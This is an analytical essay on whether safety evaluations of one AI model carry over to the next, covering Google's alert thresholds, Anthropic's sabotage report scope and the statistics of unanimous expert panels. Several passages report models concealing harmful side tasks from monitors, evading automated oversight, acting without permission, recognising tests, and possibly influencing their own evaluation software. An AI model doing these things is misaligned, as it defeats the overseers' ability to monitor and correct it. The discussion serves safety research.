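AI developers release new models too often to study each one from scratch, so they carry some findings over from one model to the next. Google has an explicit rule for this, based on an alert threshold set well below each of its capability thresholds, which it calls critical capability levels. If a model stays below the alert threshold, Google assumes that models developed before the next regular round of testing will stay below the critical level. The *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025) gives this as the reason Google tests at regular intervals, and again after exceptional jumps in ability.

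The argument here is that the model is safe because it can't do the dangerous thing. Google claims only that the next model will not improve on the last one by more than the buffer. This makes the argument better than one based on resemblance alone, because Google specifies how much the models can differ before the argument no longer holds.

The rule's early record is good but gives some reason for caution. Google concluded from its tests of Gemini 2.0 that Gemini 2.5 was unlikely to reach any critical level, and its tests of 2.5 Pro were consistent with that. But 2.5 Pro reached an alert threshold for help with cyberattacks, so Google planned to test more often and speed up its safeguards. For the other dangers, it again expected the models developed before the next round of tests to stay below the critical levels.

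Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) describes the later Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, a variant that spends more computation on reasoning. It reached the alert threshold for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and at first the company could not rule out that it had also reached the critical level. After further analysis, the company concluded that it had not. The forecast appears to have been right, but someone who relied on it without testing Deep Think would not have known how close the model was to the critical level.

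The rule depends on what Google calls approximate continuity, roughly the assumption that abilities do not jump when inputs such as computing power and research effort grow gradually. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), the Google DeepMind paper that discusses this assumption, also treats it as plausible that AI systems will automate research and speed up their own improvement, leaving very little calendar time to react. Progress can be smooth relative to its inputs and still be very fast in calendar time. A buffer that covers six months of progress at one pace covers only three months at twice that pace, so the rule is safe only if Google shortens the interval or widens the buffer as progress accelerates.

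Within a single generation, Google measures the differences between versions. In May 2025, it repeated only some of its cybersecurity tests on an updated version of Gemini 2.5 Pro, because cybersecurity was the only danger for which the earlier version had reached an alert threshold. The updated version solved 22 of 48 challenges, up from 21. Google ran its full weapons-knowledge tests for Gemini 3 Pro on "a similar earlier version". It judged from general ability tests that the final version had not materially changed, and ran a few more tests as a precaution. This seems reasonable for versions so close together, although a general test could miss an improvement in a narrow, dangerous skill.

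Google's wording may have changed since then. Google DeepMind (2025) announced a revised framework that September, and the company added further "tracked capability levels" in some areas in April 2026.

*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Campos Zabala and colleagues, 2026) raises a more basic concern about arguments from inability. Some of the abilities that would undermine such an argument also make a product more useful. For example, a model that understands its own situation is a better assistant but is also better placed to deceive. The engineers of Ariane 5 defeated their safety mechanism by accident, whereas AI developers are working to remove the inability that their safety argument relies on. Barrett and colleagues therefore want the argument to specify what observed behaviour would invalidate it.

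### Anthropic's stated scope

In its 2025 pilot report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4, Anthropic claimed that the report's argument would also cover later models within a stated scope. It listed circumstances that would cast doubt on that claim unless further investigation resolved the issue.

Some of the circumstances concern the model, such as an improvement in reasoning equal to at least three months of progress at the pace of early 2025. Others are a new method that lets a model fail less than half as often as Opus 4 on tests of its ability to commit sabotage, and a new way of reasoning that happens mostly outside text that people can read. Circumstances can also concern the setting, such as when fewer than 25 technical staff can see what the model is doing or a major government comes to rely on it for important decisions. Almost any newly fine-tuned model also needs at least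 a partial repeat of the tests for misalignment, because fine-tuning (further training that shapes a model's behaviour) can change a model's aims even when little else changes.

This is close to a written answer to all four questions. Anthropic named the mechanisms (limited ability, the absence of consistent dangerous goals, and monitoring and security) and then listed differences that could make each one fail.

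After a lighter set of tests, Anthropic also used the list to find that Opus 4.1 was within scope but Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5 were not, because Sonnet 4.5 was more capable and both models more often recognised that they were being tested. A model may behave better when it recognises a test, which weakens the evidence that it has no dangerous goals. Anthropic had released both models before it finished the report in October 2025, which suggests that such an argument may not stay current for long.

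One condition leaves room for drift because its baseline moves. Anthropic would reconsider if a new model had five times as much reinforcement learning (training by reward) as the previous model covered by the report, or gains equivalent to five times the computing power. Two successive fourfold increases would each stay under that threshold, though together they make a sixteenfold increase. The condition on reasoning avoids this problem by comparing every new model with Opus 4. NASA's tolerance for O-ring damage grew through a similar drift, as each flight made the next one look normal.

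In its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), METR agreed that the risk would also be low for other models within the report's scope, and that Opus 4.1 was one of them. The general claim is easier to accept than the claim that a particular model falls within the scope, because the scope already excludes most of the differences that would matter.

For that step, METR relied on information that was not public. Anthropic had removed its estimate of how much more effective computing power (computing power adjusted for better algorithms) it had used for Opus 4 than for Claude Sonnet 3.7, along with some details of how Opus 4.1 differed from Opus 4. METR thought that removing this material was appropriate and that the material mattered to its assessment. It saw the estimates and some of the method behind them, but could not directly verify their accuracy. Outsiders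 therefore have to rely on METR's judgement that the models were similar, which was based partly on what Anthropic told it.

### Why measured differences matter

The estimate mattered because part of the case for Opus 4 rested on experience with Sonnet 3.7. Anthropic and outside researchers had spent at least several person-years looking for dangerous aims in Sonnet 3.7 and had found no viable attempt at serious sabotage. Its behaviour also had not changed in major ways between testing and wide public use. Anthropic judged that Opus 4 was similar enough to Sonnet 3.7 for this to be partly reassuring.

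The two models' results on one sabotage test show how far such a judgement can be relied on. In the test, a model must complete an ordinary task and a harmful side task while another model monitors it for suspicious behaviour. The table gives the percentage of attempts in which each model completed the side task without raising much suspicion.

| Setting | Sonnet 3.7 | Opus 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Written reasoning on, and visible to the monitor | 11% | 0% |
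| Written reasoning off, no private notes | 11% | 17% |
| Written reasoning off, with private notes hidden from the monitor | 16% | 26% |

Opus 4 was worse than its predecessor, Sonnet 3.7, at concealing a side task when the monitor could read its reasoning, because it kept mentioning the task there even when told not to. It was better at concealment in the other two settings. Sonnet 3.7's figures would therefore have overestimated Opus 4's ability in the first setting and underestimated it in the others. Both models' success rates were low, which supports Anthropic's broad conclusion, but part of that safety depended on the monitor's access to the reasoning, which a developer can change.

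Claude Opus 4.6 is a similar case. Anthropic found that its overall rate of misaligned behaviour was comparable to that of its predecessor, Opus 4.5, but that it was better at completing suspicious side tasks without attracting the attention of automated monitors and sometimes took risky actions on a computer without asking permission. Anthropic judged that neither change was serious enough to affect the release, and it may well be right. But if monitoring is part of what kept Opus 4.5 safe, better concealment could defeat that safeguard, and the overall rate of misaligned behaviour would not reveal this.

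Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 performed similarly on one measure of ability and very differently on another. They scored 80.9% and 80.8% on a set of real software problems, but 37.6% and 68.8% on a set of abstract visual puzzles. Whether Opus 4.6 counts as a small step from Opus 4.5 depends on which of these abilities is more relevant to the danger in question, and judging that again requires knowing the mechanism.

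Tests that compare a new model with its predecessors can themselves depend on the assumption that the models are alike. Anthropic's staff used Opus 4.6 extensively, under time pressure, to fix the software that tested it. Anthropic acknowledged that a misaligned model could have used this to influence its own results, but did not think the risk was significant. It had found no evidence of dangerous goals in the model, and it believed that models trained under its current practices were unlikely to have them. That belief came largely from experience with earlier models, so Anthropic's confidence in the tests rested partly on the assumption that Opus 4.6 was like them.

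Anthropic stated the same belief more generally in its sabotage report on Opus 4.6. As METR (2026) summarises it, any model trained under the company's standard practices in the near future is "relatively unlikely to have dangerous coherent misaligned goals". In Norton's terms, the strength of this inference depends on whether models trained under those practices are alike in the relevant respect, as samples of bismuth are, or vary, as samples of wax do. Nobody yet knows enough about how training produces goals to be sure. Anthropic's pilot report gives some reason to suspect that they vary, since it describes alignment as very sensitive to the details of fine-tuning.

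Inferences about a new model's safety from its predecessor are most reliable when the two were trained in nearly the same way, the developer has measured the differences that bear on the mechanism, and people will use the new model in much the same way. New abilities, a better scaffold, a new tool or a setting with fewer people watching can make these inferences fail. The developer of Opus 4.1 could point to all three conditions. For most new flagship models, the developer has deliberately given up at least one.

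### The invented model

In the invented example, the developer knows that the earlier model caused no serious harm in a year but has not established why. The table lists four possible reasons, along with what would show that each still applies and what could defeat it.

| Why the earlier model caused no serious harm | What would show that this carries over | What could defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| It lacked the ability | Equally low scores on tests of that ability, with the best available tools | Further training or a better scaffold |
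| It had the ability but no tendency to use it harmfully | Nearly identical training, and similar behaviour when it cannot tell that it is under test | Changes in fine-tuning; greater awareness of tests |
| Filters and human checks stopped it | The same safeguards, tested against the new model | Better concealment; use where nobody checks |
| Nobody gave it an opportunity | The same users, tools and permissions | Wider access or more autonomy |

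The developer should ask each specialist which row they are relying on. If the new model is more capable than the old one, specialists who relied on the first row no longer have a reason for their conclusion, however similar the two models are in other ways. If the developer also plans to let the new model run unsupervised for days, the third and fourth rows are in doubt as well. Relying on several rows is safer than relying on one only if a single change would not undermine them all. For example, an increase in ability could let a model both cause harm and get past the filters.

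If the developer can't identify a mechanism that kept the past system safe, its only evidence is that system's year without serious harm. By the "proven in use" formula, that year would support 99% confidence only that serious harms happen, on average, less than 4.6 times a year. Even this bound would apply only to an exact copy of the system that people used in the same way.

A known mechanism can support a much stronger claim, but the comparison is then only as reliable as the judgement that the same mechanism applies to the new model. Suppose the specialists settle on the first row and are 90% sure that the new model also lacks the dangerous ability. If they are wrong, the earlier model's record is not evidence about the new one. The resemblance therefore gives them about 90% confidence, and they would need other evidence, such as direct tests of the ability, to be more confident.

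## How much does agreement add to one expert's judgement?

Suppose the new model's resemblance to the old one leaves a 10% chance that the new one is unsafe, and all 16 specialists then say it is safe. Their agreement should reduce the 10%, but how much depends almost entirely on how likely it is that all 16 would be wrong for the same reason.

### If the experts were independent

In 1785, the French mathematician Condorcet published the classic argument for trusting a group. Suppose the members of a jury vote independently, and each has the same probability, above one half, of voting correctly. Then the probability that the majority is right approaches 1 as the jury grows. If each juror is right 60% of the time, the majority in a jury of 11 is right about 75% of the time, and the majority in a jury of 101 about 98%.

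Jurors' votes are independent, in the sense used here, if one juror's vote doesn't help us predict another's once we know whether the defendant is guilty. Good jurors can be independent and still tend to agree, because they are all responding to the same facts.

Each of our hypothetical experts approves about 90% of safe models and 30% of unsafe ones, so one approval has a likelihood ratio of 3. If all 16 experts approve a model and their judgements are independent, the ratios multiply to 3¹⁶, or about 43 million. With prior odds of 9 to 1 that the model is safe, the chance that it is unsafe falls from 10% to about 2.6 in a billion. Sixteen opinions from people who each approve about 30% of unsafe models don't justify that much confidence.

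### A 5% chance of a shared error

Now add a 5% chance that something leads every specialist to say "safe" whatever the truth. They might all have read the same faulty test report, for instance. The rest of the time they judge independently, as before. If *c* is the chance of the shared error and *n* is the number of experts, the likelihood ratio of unanimous approval is

(*c* + (1 − *c*)0.9ⁿ) / (*c* + (1 − *c*)0.3ⁿ).

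The top line is the probability that all *n* experts approve a safe model, and the bottom line is the probability that they all approve an unsafe one. The table shows the results for *c* = 0.05, starting from odds of 9 to 1.

| Experts, all saying "safe" | Likelihood ratio if independent | Likelihood ratio with a 5% chance of shared error | Chance that the model is unsafe, with shared error |
|---|---|---|---|
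| 1 | 3 | 2.7 | 4.0% |
| 2 | 9 | 6.0 | 1.8% |
| 4 | 81 | 11.7 | 0.9% |
| 5 | 243 | 11.7 | 0.9% |
| 8 | 6,561 | 9.2 | 1.2% |
| 16 | about 43 million | 4.5 | 2.4% |

Agreement among the 16 experts is weaker evidence than agreement between two independent experts. It lowers the estimated chance that the model is unsafe to 2.4%, roughly nine million times what it would be if all 16 were independent.

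Suppose that of 10,000 such models, 9,000 are safe and 1,000 are unsafe. The shared error affects 5% of each group, so all 16 experts approve 450 safe models and 50 unsafe ones regardless of whether they are safe. The experts unanimously approve only 1,584 of the other 8,550 safe models, because 16 people who each reject one safe model in ten will usually produce at least one rejection. Independent mistakes almost never lead all 16 to approve an unsafe model. Of the 2,084 unanimous approvals, 50, or 2.4%, are therefore for unsafe models. The shared error was present in 500 of the 2,084 cases, so unanimity raises the chance of a shared error from 5% to 24%.

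The numerator cannot exceed 1 and the denominator cannot fall below *c*, so the ratio cannot exceed 1/*c*, which is 20 in this example. Using better experts, or more of them, does not raise this limit. Moving from 90% confidence to 99.99% requires a ratio of 1,111, so *c*, the chance of a shared error, would have to be below 0.09%. A developer would probably struggle to establish that about its own panel.

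### When unanimity is a warning

Gunn, Chapeau-Blondeau and colleagues (2016), in *Too good to be true*, studied this effect in general. In their model, a measurement usually works but has a small chance of being in a hidden failure state, in which it tends to give the same answer whatever the truth. One of their examples is a Roman pot found in Britain that is initially equally likely to have been made in Britain or Italy. A test for a trace element in British clay is wrong 30% of the time. However, 1% of pots come from makers who added the element themselves, and these test positive 90% of the time wherever they were made. Confidence that the pot is British peaks after five positive tests in a row. Further positive results make it more likely that the pot came from one of the unusual makers, so confidence falls back towards 50%.

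Gunn and colleagues give the example of a police identity parade, using error rates from experiments with simulated crimes. In those experiments, 48% of witnesses failed to pick out the culprit when he was in the parade, and 80% picked someone when he was absent. Gunn and colleagues spread the mistaken choices from culprit-absent parades evenly over six people, which gives each witness about a 13% chance of picking an innocent suspect. They also assume that 1% of parades are biased, perhaps because the suspect looks conspicuous, and that witnesses at a biased parade pick the suspect 90% of the time, whether or not he is guilty.

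In this model, confidence in the suspect's guilt starts at 50%, peaks at about 94% after three unanimous witnesses, and falls to about 52% after 13. Even if the suspect is guilty, 13 witnesses in a row would all identify them in only about one in 4,900 unbiased parades, compared with a quarter of biased ones. A much smaller chance of bias only delays the decline. If one parade in 10,000 is biased, confidence peaks at five witnesses, and ten unanimous witnesses are less convincing than three.

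The researchers apply the same reasoning to a rule in the Talmud, under which the Sanhedrin, a court of 23 judges for most capital crimes, had to acquit a defendant whom it unanimously found guilty. They use estimates of how often modern juries err, and assume that in a flawed trial each judge votes "guilty" 95% of the time. Under these assumptions, the probability of guilt falls as the vote nears unanimity, so the rule would have prevented some wrongful convictions. The researchers acknowledge that judges who talk to each other do not vote independently, and that the calculated probabilities are unlikely to be exactly right. The rule may have had a different purpose, since the Talmud's stated reason is that the court must wait a day in case someone finds a new argument for the defence.

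Something similar can happen with our 16 specialists. Suppose that a shared error makes each of them 95% likely to say "safe", rather than certain to. Unanimous approval then has a likelihood ratio of 9, fifteen approvals and one objection have a ratio of about 18, and 13 approvals and three objections have a ratio of about 75. The ratio rises because the objections are evidence against safety but stronger evidence against a shared error. This holds only if people reach their objections on their own, so a developer gains nothing by appointing someone to disagree.

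### When unanimity is what we should expect

Another of Gunn and colleagues' examples shows that extra agreement need not lower confidence. Cryptographic software often has to check that a large number is prime. A number that is not prime passes one round of the Rabin–Miller test at most a quarter of the time, so the chance that it passes 64 rounds should be at most 1 in 2¹²⁸. But over a month, there is a chance of about 2.6 × 10⁻¹³ that an error in ordinary computer memory changes a single bit in a way that makes the program accept every number. That is more than 2⁸⁰ times the intended risk. Memory that detects and corrects errors reduces the risk of this failure, but running more rounds does not.

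Here confidence levels off without falling, because a prime number passes every round and a long run of passes is therefore not suspicious. The same applies to experts when the question is easy. If each specialist approved 99% of safe models instead of 90%, the ratio for 16 approvals would be about 17 instead of 4.5. If every specialist always approved a safe model, each extra approval would bring the ratio closer to 20.

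To interpret a unanimous panel, we need to know how often competent people would disagree about a system that really is safe. We would expect 16 engineers to agree that a bridge needs foundations, because that is an easy question. Whether a new AI model could be adapted within a few months to do dangerous work is much harder to judge, and some honest disagreement would be normal.

In *Too good to be true: when overwhelming mathematics fails to convince*, the statistician Andrew Gelman criticised how readily people applied the identity-parade result to real parades. He found the mathematics interesting and relevant to some real problems, but the paper contained no data on actual parades, and he suspected that its surprising conclusion depended heavily on an assumption of independence. Readers of his blog pointed out that if the culprit has a striking feature, every witness will recognise him,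 and their unanimity shows only that he was easy to recognise.

The criticism is right, and it applies to experts too. Our formula gives each expert a separate 10% chance of rejecting each safe model. But perhaps 80% of safe models are so plainly safe that every expert approves them, while each expert approves only half of the rest. Each expert would still approve 90% of safe models overall, but all 16 would approve a safe model 80% of the time instead of 19%. The ratio for unanimous approval would rise from 4.5 to about 16.

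Dependence can also lower the ratio. If one unsafe model in ten also looks safe to everybody, and the experts' overall approval rate for unsafe models is still 30%, the ratio drops to 5.6. A developer can measure each expert's approval rate without learning which of these cases it is in. So Gelman's objection undermines the claim that confidence must fall after some particular number of witnesses, but it does not justify returning to a ratio of 43 million. The limit of 1/*c* holds however the experts' honest judgements depend on each other.

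### Experts who share the same evidence

A whole panel can be wrong even if every member reasons correctly. *A model of jury decisions where all jurors have the same evidence* (Dietrich and List, 2004) gives the example of an innocent person whose hair the wind blows to a crime scene. Every juror hears about the hair, and even a perfectly rational juror might convict.

Condorcet's theorem would apply if each juror had seen the crime from a different angle and so had separate evidence. But jurors in a courtroom, and arguably the members of many expert panels, all examine the same evidence, so their votes are not independent in the sense the theorem requires. If you knew that a defendant was guilty and heard that the first ten jurors had voted to acquit, you would conclude that the evidence was misleading and expect the eleventh to acquit as well.

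Dietrich and List therefore assume that votes are independent given the evidence, rather than given the truth. They also assume that each juror is more likely than not to agree with an ideal observer, who does not know the truth but interprets the evidence as well as anyone could. As the jury grows, the majority becomes almost certain to agree with this observer, who may still be wrong. The probability of a correct verdict approaches the probability that the evidence is not misleading, because extra jurors can only correct misreadings of the evidence.

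In the invented example, suppose an ideal observer of the developer's evidence would call 95% of safe models and 5% of unsafe ones "safe", and each specialist has an 80% chance of agreeing with the observer. One approval has a likelihood ratio of 3.3. Five approvals together have a ratio of 18.7, and 16 have a ratio of 19.0, which is the limit for any number of specialists. If the prior odds that the model is safe are 9 to 1, unanimous approval cannot reduce the chance that it is unsafe below about 0.6%. Dietrich and List draw the same conclusion about courts. If the evidence cannot support a probability of guilt above the threshold for conviction, even a unanimous jury of ten million will not justify convicting.

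In this model, further agreement stops raising confidence but never lowers it. Unanimity can lower confidence in an identity parade because a biased parade makes witnesses agree more than accurate identification would. Here, misleading evidence looks just like good evidence and produces as much disagreement, so nobody can detect it by counting votes.

In this model, the developer would learn far more from 16 people by dividing them into teams with different evidence than by giving them all the same evidence. Four teams of four could each examine one body of evidence, such as tests of ability, records of use, the details of training or attempts to defeat the safeguards. If each body of evidence were as reliable as before and misled people independently of the others, unanimous approval from all four teams would have a ratio of about 98,000 instead of 19. This figure is optimistic, because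 even a 1% chance of an error common to all four teams would limit the ratio to 100.

### How many independent experts is a panel worth?

Experts often give numbers instead of votes, in which case correlation is another way to measure their dependence. Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, showed that dependent sources carry as much information as a smaller number of independent ones. They found the upper limits "remarkably low".

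In the simplest case, *k* experts are equally accurate and the errors of any two have the same correlation, *ρ*. If σ² is the variance of one expert's error, the variance of the error in their average is σ²(1 + (*k* − 1)*ρ*)/*k*. For *n* independent experts it would be σ²/*n*. Setting the two equal gives the number of independent experts to which the panel is equivalent:

*n* = *k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*ρ*).

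As *k* grows, this approaches 1/*ρ*.

| Correlation between any two experts' errors | Independent experts equivalent to a panel of 16 | Limit for a panel of any size |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 16 | none |
| 0.1 | 6.4 | 10 |
| 0.3 | 2.9 | 3.3 |
| 0.5 | 1.9 | 2 |
| 0.8 | 1.2 | 1.25 |

At a correlation of 0.3, the 16 specialists are worth about 2.9 independent ones, and a seventeenth would add only 0.02. Morrison and Schmittlein (1991), in *How Many Forecasters Do You Really Have?*, say that one more correlated expert usually adds very little information. *Why Are Experts Correlated?* concludes that consulting many experts often isn't worthwhile, though it notes that levels of agreement differ widely between fields.

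These results concern errors in numerical estimates, so they do not translate exactly into votes of "safe" and "not safe". As a rough guide, 2.9 independent approvals with a ratio of 3 each would give a combined ratio of about 24. That is closer to the 4.5 from the shared-error calculation than to 43 million, although the shared-error calculation models dependence quite differently.

Correlated experts also give similar estimates, which makes a panel's judgement look more certain than it is. An article on INSEAD Knowledge, a business school site, warns companies that ten similar experts may provide only as much information as two or three independent ones, and that the spread of their forecasts may considerably understate the uncertainty. If 16 specialists all estimate a risk at between 1% and 2%, they could still all be far from the true figure, because the range measures only how much they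 differ from one another.

### Where dependence comes from

Shared data is the most obvious source of shared error. All 16 specialists may have read the same test results, in which case a flaw in the tests would mislead them all. Asking them to read the results separately would prevent them from copying each other but would not remove the flaw.

A shared analogy can have the same effect even when the data are sound. If all 16 specialists judge the new model safe because it resembles one that caused no harm, a single difference that invalidates the comparison undermines all 16 judgements. The resemblance can also be counted twice. The calculations above already use it to set the prior odds of 9 to 1, so if it is also the specialists' only reason for saying "safe", their approval adds almost nothing to those odds.

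How a developer selects its panel can produce agreement even if the members' reasoning is sound. If 30% of all experts would approve an unsafe model, a developer with a list of about 54 experts could expect to find 16 who approve it. Few developers would deliberately choose only those 16. But people who think a company's models are dangerous may decline to work there, or leave, and managers tend to consult colleagues whose judgement they already trust, so the panel can have the same bias as one chosen to approve the model.

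Deference reduces the number of separate judgements. Suppose the specialists speak in turn, and after two have said "safe", the other 14 go along with them. Observers count 16 approvals, but only two people made up their own minds, so the ratio is 9. The philosopher Alvin Goldman describes an extreme case in which everyone in a group blindly follows a guru, and the group's agreement carries no more weight than the guru's opinion.

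Incentives can lead people to hide disagreements they know about. In 1956, the US National Academy of Sciences published a report by leading geneticists on the biological effects of radiation. According to the philosopher John Beatty, the geneticists presented a consensus despite major disagreements about what levels were safe. They worried that physicists would otherwise claim authority over radiation safety, and thought the public could not cope well with scientific uncertainty. Employees who assess their own company's product have more personal reasons to stay silent, including their pay and their colleagues' good opinion.

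Several of these causes can act at once. For about 30 years from the mid-1950s, the medical consensus was that excess stomach acid caused peptic ulcers. An influential 1954 paper by a prominent scientist had seemed to refute the rival theory that bacteria caused them. Accepted physiology suggested that bacteria could not live in stomach acid. Drug companies had little interest in curing ulcers with a single course of antibiotics when patients were taking antacids indefinitely. In 1984, Barry Marshall helped overturn the consensus by infecting himself with the bacteria and curing himself with antibiotics, and he later shared a Nobel Prize for the work. The doctors who had agreed about acid had accepted the same false conclusion for different reasons, rather than because of a single shared bias.

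### When a consensus deserves trust

Agreement can still be worth relying on. Most people who accept that HIV causes AIDS have never examined the evidence, and they are right to rely on the scientists who have. In *When is consensus knowledge based?*, Boaz Miller argues that we should trust a consensus when shared knowledge explains it better than alternatives such as luck, misleading circumstances or a decision to present a united front. He argues that this is likely when three conditions hold together.

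The members must share standards of evidence and basic concepts, so that they are agreeing about the same thing. Miller calls this social calibration, which is unrelated to statistical calibration. The consensus must also rest on varied lines of evidence that all appear to support it. Finally, its members must be socially diverse, with different backgrounds, employers and interests.

Miller defends the requirement of diversity even when the evidence is varied. In an invented case, studies of many kinds find that passive smoking does not cause lung cancer, but tobacco companies turn out to have helped pay for all of them. Despite the different methods, a common interest could explain the results. Diversity also gives some protection against biases that nobody has thought of, much as random assignment in a medical trial balances causes that the researchers don't know about.

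Goldman gives weight to a second expert's agreement only to the extent that she reached her view at least partly independently of the first. Miller objects that scientists often reach better-supported conclusions by criticising each other's work and dividing up the labour, which makes their opinions interdependent. This is a fair objection to treating dependence as simply bad, because sixteen specialists who argue for a week may find an error that none would have found alone. Discussion can reduce each person's chance of approving an unsafe model while making any remaining mistakes more widely shared. A developer can get some of the benefits of both discussion and independence by recording each person's opinion before the discussion and again after it.

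Miller does not require a consensus to be complete. If each of 100 people has a 95% chance of accepting some claim, the chance that all 100 will accept it is about 0.6%, while the chance that more than 90 will is about 97%. We should therefore normally expect wide agreement with a few dissenters from a large group that knows something, which fits the reasoning of Gunn and colleagues.

The invented panel does badly on Miller's conditions. All 16 specialists said "safe" without specifying a rate of harm, so we do not know whether they agree about anything precise. Anthropic's follow-up conversations about Opus 4.6 suggested that real panels can have the same problem. The developer also chose all the invented specialists, and they rely mainly on one line of evidence, the resemblance to the earlier model.

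A mistaken consensus can appear to meet these conditions. A doctor in 1965 who applied them to the acid theory of ulcers might well have thought that it passed. Its supporters used the same concepts and worked in many countries and institutions, and the experimental and physiological evidence appeared to agree. Contrary evidence existed, but the field's leading figures did not take it seriously, and an outsider would have struggled to tell whether they were unjustly neglecting it or rightly dismissing a bad theory. Miller accepts that the conditions do not guarantee knowledge and that a consensus can meet them to varying degrees. They help us decide whether to trust a consensus at all, but they do not yield a probability, so we cannot use them to determine whether it supports 90% confidence or 99.99%.

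Diversity cannot remove every shared error. A panel drawn from rival companies, universities and governments would be much less likely to share an employer's bias, but its members would all have learned about AI from the same few years of models, and none would have experience of a kind of failure that has not yet happened. If a new model breaks a pattern that held for all the earlier ones, it could surprise them all.

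### One company and the wider field

Sixteen specialists at one company may agree on a question about which their field is divided. In late 2023, Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences and journals. Between 38% and 51% of respondents, depending on the wording of the question, gave at least a 10% chance that advanced AI would lead to outcomes as bad as human extinction. But 68% thought good outcomes from superhuman AI were more likely than bad ones, including many who saw a serious risk. MIT's later survey also found widespread concern, but the final answers were not fully independent because it used the Delphi method.

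Surveys of a whole field have their own problems. People who choose to answer questions about the future of AI may differ from those who do not, few AI researchers have studied catastrophic risk, and opinions may have changed a lot since 2023. Changing the wording of a question can also move the share of worried researchers from 38% to 51%, which suggests that many respondents had no settled probability in mind.

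Still, we can compare a panel's answers with the spread across the field. If 38% of a field puts a risk at 10% or more, the chance that 16 researchers picked at random will all put it lower is about one in 2,100. If the share is 51%, the chance is about one in 90,000. A company whose 16 experts all put the risk below 10% would have learned very little about the risk, because its panel would almost certainly not be a random sample of the field.

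A safety claim about one model is narrower than a claim about the long-term effects of AI, so someone who fears those effects can consistently believe that this year's model cannot do a researcher's job. The company's staff may agree because they know things about the model that outsiders do not, or because they work in the same place, and the number of people who agree does not help us tell which. If outside researchers had the same access and reached the same conclusion, the company's culture would be a less likely explanation for its staff's agreement.

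The most informative people to ask are those who reject most of what they see. Suppose an outside critic uses her own evidence and approves half of safe models and 3% of unsafe ones. Her approval has a likelihood ratio of about 17, nearly four times the ratio for 16 unanimous specialists who have a 5% chance of a shared error.

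## How accurate are expert judgements of risk, and how can they be tested?

The critic's approval carries more weight than the panel's only if she approves just 3% of unsafe models, and that rate has to be measured. Researchers have compared the judgements of engineers, physicists, programmers and AI forecasters with what later happened. Many of these experts were overconfident, but they did not all err in the same direction.

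### Engineers and physicists

Engineers who assess safety-critical machinery often have to combine test results, design details and the developer's methods into one judgement about how often it will fail. Strigini (1996), in *Engineering judgement in reliability and safety and its limits*, reviewed psychological research on how well people do this. He concluded that nobody should rely on such a judgement without examining the particular expert and problem. He acknowledged that his main source took a pessimistic view of human reasoning, and that few experiments had involved practising professionals.

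By his account, experts are fairly good at finding flaws in a design because they recognise patterns they have seen before. They are much worse at estimating the probability of rare events. People tend to judge things by how closely they resemble a typical example and to neglect how common such things are, which is a danger for any argument by analogy. They also underestimate the likelihood of events they find hard to imagine, and adjust too little from the first number they think of.

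In one experiment that Strigini describes, engineers predicted how high builders could raise an embankment before it collapsed. The predictions fell into two clusters, and the embankment collapsed at a height between them, outside the 95% confidence limits of both. In another experiment, software engineers believed they found more bugs by running programs than by inspecting them, but they had found more by inspecting them, according to the experiment's log.

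Physicists have better data and theories than most experts, and they report a margin of error with each measurement. *Assessing uncertainty in physical constants* (Henrion and Fischhoff, 1986) examined past margins and found that they consistently understated the actual errors. If 98% ranges are accurate, 2% of true values should fall outside them. According to the study's figures as given on the blog Overcoming Bias, 7% fell outside for 306 estimates of particle properties. In seven other sets of 14 to 40 estimates, the share ranged from 7% to 57%, with a median of 14%. When psychologists ask experts and lay people for 98% ranges, 20–45% of true values typically fall outside them. The physicists therefore did better than most people, but true values still fell outside their ranges several times more often than the expected 2%.

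Overconfidence of this size matters most for rare events. Shlyakhter (1994) measured it in physical constants, population projections and energy forecasts, and proposed using past errors to widen new risk estimates. He replaced the tail of the usual bell curve with one that shrinks exponentially at a rate fitted to the data. If, for illustration, the chance of an error fell by a factor of about 2.7 with each extra reported standard deviation, about 10% of true values would fall outside a 98% range, which is within the span that Henrion and Fischhoff found. The chance of an error larger than five standard deviations would be about one in 150, compared with one in 1.7 million under the bell curve.

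### When experience makes judgement reliable

Strigini gives three conditions for becoming an expert judge of risk. The person must have seen many problems of the same kind, found out the right answers, and had information relevant enough to predict from. Weather forecasters meet all three conditions and are well calibrated. They forecast often, learn the outcome quickly and receive scores that affect their pay. Reporters who specialise in horse racing are also well calibrated. Doctors are not, and studies found that their clinical judgement did not improve with experience.

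Experts don't get this kind of feedback about rare disasters. Someone who says that a system will fail less than once in a billion hours cannot have learned to recognise such systems from experience, because nobody has watched one for long enough. Strigini thinks it is more reasonable to trust an expert who says that a system will miss such a target, because that expert has probably seen systems fail.

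AI specialists meet the conditions for only some questions. They find out within hours whether a model can fix a particular bug, but none of them has seen a model cause a catastrophe. Even after using a model for a long time, they may not know how much it helps.

### Programmers who thought AI made them faster

In early 2025, METR ran a randomised trial that compared programmers' beliefs about AI with a measurement. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025) describes how 16 developers completed 246 real tasks, such as fixing bugs, in large open-source projects they had worked on for an average of five years. Before each task, they forecast how long it would take with and without AI. A simulated coin toss then determined whether they could use it. METR also asked economists and machine-learning experts to predict the result, and paid them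 more for accurate answers.

| Source of the estimate | Effect of AI on time per task |
|---|---|
| 34 experts in economics, before the result | 39% less |
| 54 experts in machine learning, before the result | 38% less |
| Developers, before the tasks | 24% less |
| Developers, after the study | 20% less |
| Measurement | 19% more |

The confidence interval for the measurement ran from 2% to 39% more time, so everyone had overestimated how useful AI would be. The two groups of experts came from different disciplines but missed by almost the same amount, so averaging their 88 forecasts would not have helped.

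The developers had a fair idea of which tasks would take longest. The correlation between their forecast and actual times was about 0.6 both with AI and without it. But they were wrong about how much AI changed the time a task took. They could not observe this because nobody did the same task both ways, and using AI for many more hours would not have changed that.

The trial covered a small group who knew their projects unusually well, and fewer than half had previously used the main AI tool that METR supplied. The tools it tested are also now old. METR (2026) began a second trial in August 2025, with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones, on more than 800 tasks. This time the original developers took 18% less time with AI (interval from 38% less to 9% more), and the new developers took 4% less (interval from 15% less to 9% more).

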